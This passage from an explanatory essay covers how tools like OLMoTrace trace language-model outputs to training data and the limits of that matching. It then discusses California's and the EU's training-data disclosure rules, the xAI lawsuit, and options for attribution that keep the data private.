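If a model writes "the cat ran", that text would fall between suffixes 4 and 5 in the sorted list. Sorting puts similar beginnings together, so one of these two suffixes must share the longest beginning with it. Here it is suffix 5, and the match is "the cat". The software repeats the search from each later token in the answer. Starting from "cat", it finds only "cat", which it discards because the longer match already contains it. Each search takes about 40 comparisons in each of the 12 parts of the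 real index.

The full process has five steps:

1. Find all the longest matches that stay within one sentence and one line and don't begin or end partway through a word.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones. The software multiplies together how common each token in a match is, and keeps the matches with the lowest results. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten passages for each match, picking at random if there are more.
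4. Merge overlapping matches, and passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the question and answer as the search terms.

In a test on 98 conversations, the answers averaged 458 tokens, so step 2 would keep about 23 matches for an answer of average length. The first three steps took 4.46 seconds on a machine without graphics processors. GPT-4o judged the top document relevant in 63% of the conversations.

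None of the five steps measures influence. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data. If thousands of other pages also state this fact, removing the pages OLMoTrace displays wouldn't change the model's answer. In another example, the model correctly calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the same line of working appeared in its training data. The match doesn't show whether the model memorised that line or learned the general method from other problems.

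Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. They assume that documents with matching text are likely to be influential, but they didn't retrain a model to check. Berdoz and colleagues' results for keyword search give the assumption some support.

A document can also be the source of an output without matching it exactly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts a match, leaving short fragments that many files share. OLMoTrace did better than a method called HST on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than HST on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

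### What California requires

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to describe their training data, though not to publish it. They must post a "high-level summary" on their websites for generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. The law's current wording, recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal information, how the developer cleaned them and when it collected them. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

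OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in a few paragraphs and doesn't name any datasets. It lists the sources as publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The datasets contain trillions of tokens and may include copyrighted and personal material. OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and is still doing so.

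The newsletter Popular AI (2026) considers what such a summary can do for an illustrator in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Suppose she posted a drawing online in 2021, and an OpenAI model now generates a picture very like it. She asks the company which training images shaped that picture. From the summary, she can learn that OpenAI was collecting public data when she posted the drawing. To answer her question, she would also need to know:

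1. whether OpenAI collected the drawing
2. whether it kept the drawing after cleaning the data
3. whether it used the drawing to train this particular model
4. whether the drawing affected this picture

A complete list of the model's training images would settle the first three points but not the fourth. No dataset summary, however detailed, could settle the fourth, because the summary is the same for every picture the model generates.

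Even this limited duty is in dispute. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and forces the company to give up trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 a district judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November and the law remained in effect. The appeal concerns only that refusal, so the constitutional questions could remain open after it. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry the ruling could threaten other transparency laws.

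### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act imposes two relevant duties. One, in Article 53, requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when it took effect. Providers use the European Commission's template to name large public datasets and the website domains that supplied the most scraped content. The summary might therefore list the site where the illustrator posted her drawing, but not the drawing itself.

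The other duty is to explain individual decisions. Under the AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), people can ask for an explanation if they are significantly harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". If the simulated lender were in the EU, it could tell the applicant that the 35.4% estimate had ruled out automatic approval, and give the officer's main reasons for refusing. The article doesn't mention training data, so the lender probably wouldn't have to identify any past loans.

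It is less clear when people can use this right. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the 2 August 2026 start date for the AI Act's *Article 86* but postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems, including the rules for classifying them, to 2 December 2027. The Act will cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. This most likely means that a borrower refused a loan today can't yet rely on Article 86, and might not be able to in 2028 if the lender keeps the same system.

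### Why developers keep the data secret

Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI's complaint described training datasets as trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI later argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replied that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the district judge also objected to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The trade secret argument is plausible for a detailed list of sources, since a rival could use the list to avoid the work of choosing good data, but it is much weaker for a statement as general as OpenAI's.

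Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold individual examples. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make personal information in the training data easier to find. If the lender showed the applicant the five most influential past loans, it would reveal other borrowers' finances. Removing names might not protect those borrowers, because occupation, state, income and loan amount can together identify someone.

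Copyright owners could also use a detailed list of the training data as evidence against the developer, which gives developers a reason for secrecy besides competition and privacy.

### Tracing without publishing the data

A developer could let outsiders search its training data without releasing it. OLMoTrace can work for any language model if the developer running it has the full training data. The developer could answer only yes or no instead of showing the matching passages. People could still use those answers to test guesses about someone's private life, so the developer might limit searches to people who can show that they own the work they are searching for.

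An auditor could go further than matching. The illustrator would send the auditor her drawing and the generated picture. The auditor would search the company's systems for copies of the drawing and estimate their combined influence on the picture, then report the result, the method and the method's accuracy on similar models, without revealing anyone else's images. For a large image generator, the auditor might often find that the drawing was in the training data but that removing it would have no measurable effect.

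This works only if the auditor receives all the data. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta listed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and the judge doubted that the list was complete. A developer could deposit a hash of every training file with a third party before training begins. The auditor could then check that nobody had removed or changed a file since, but not that the deposit was complete.

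Wührl and colleagues propose first deciding what attribution is for. Creators, users, publishers, platforms and AI companies would negotiate its purpose separately for each use, such as fact-checking or help with creative writing. They would agree on which parts of an output need a source and how to provide it, then test whether the result serves that purpose. A newsworthy claim needs a source, for example, but a common fact like "grass is green" does not. Text matching might find the source of some facts, but not of a writing style.

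The purpose also determines how much access people need. Wührl and colleagues point out that creators could be paid through a blanket licence without anyone tracing individual outputs, whereas a writer who wants to build a reputation needs to be named. Under such a licence, creators would need to know only whether their work was in the training data. But they have much less bargaining power than large companies, which is one reason the researchers support collective bargaining. Unless the company first disclosed something about its training data, the illustrator would have to negotiate without knowing whether it had used her drawings.
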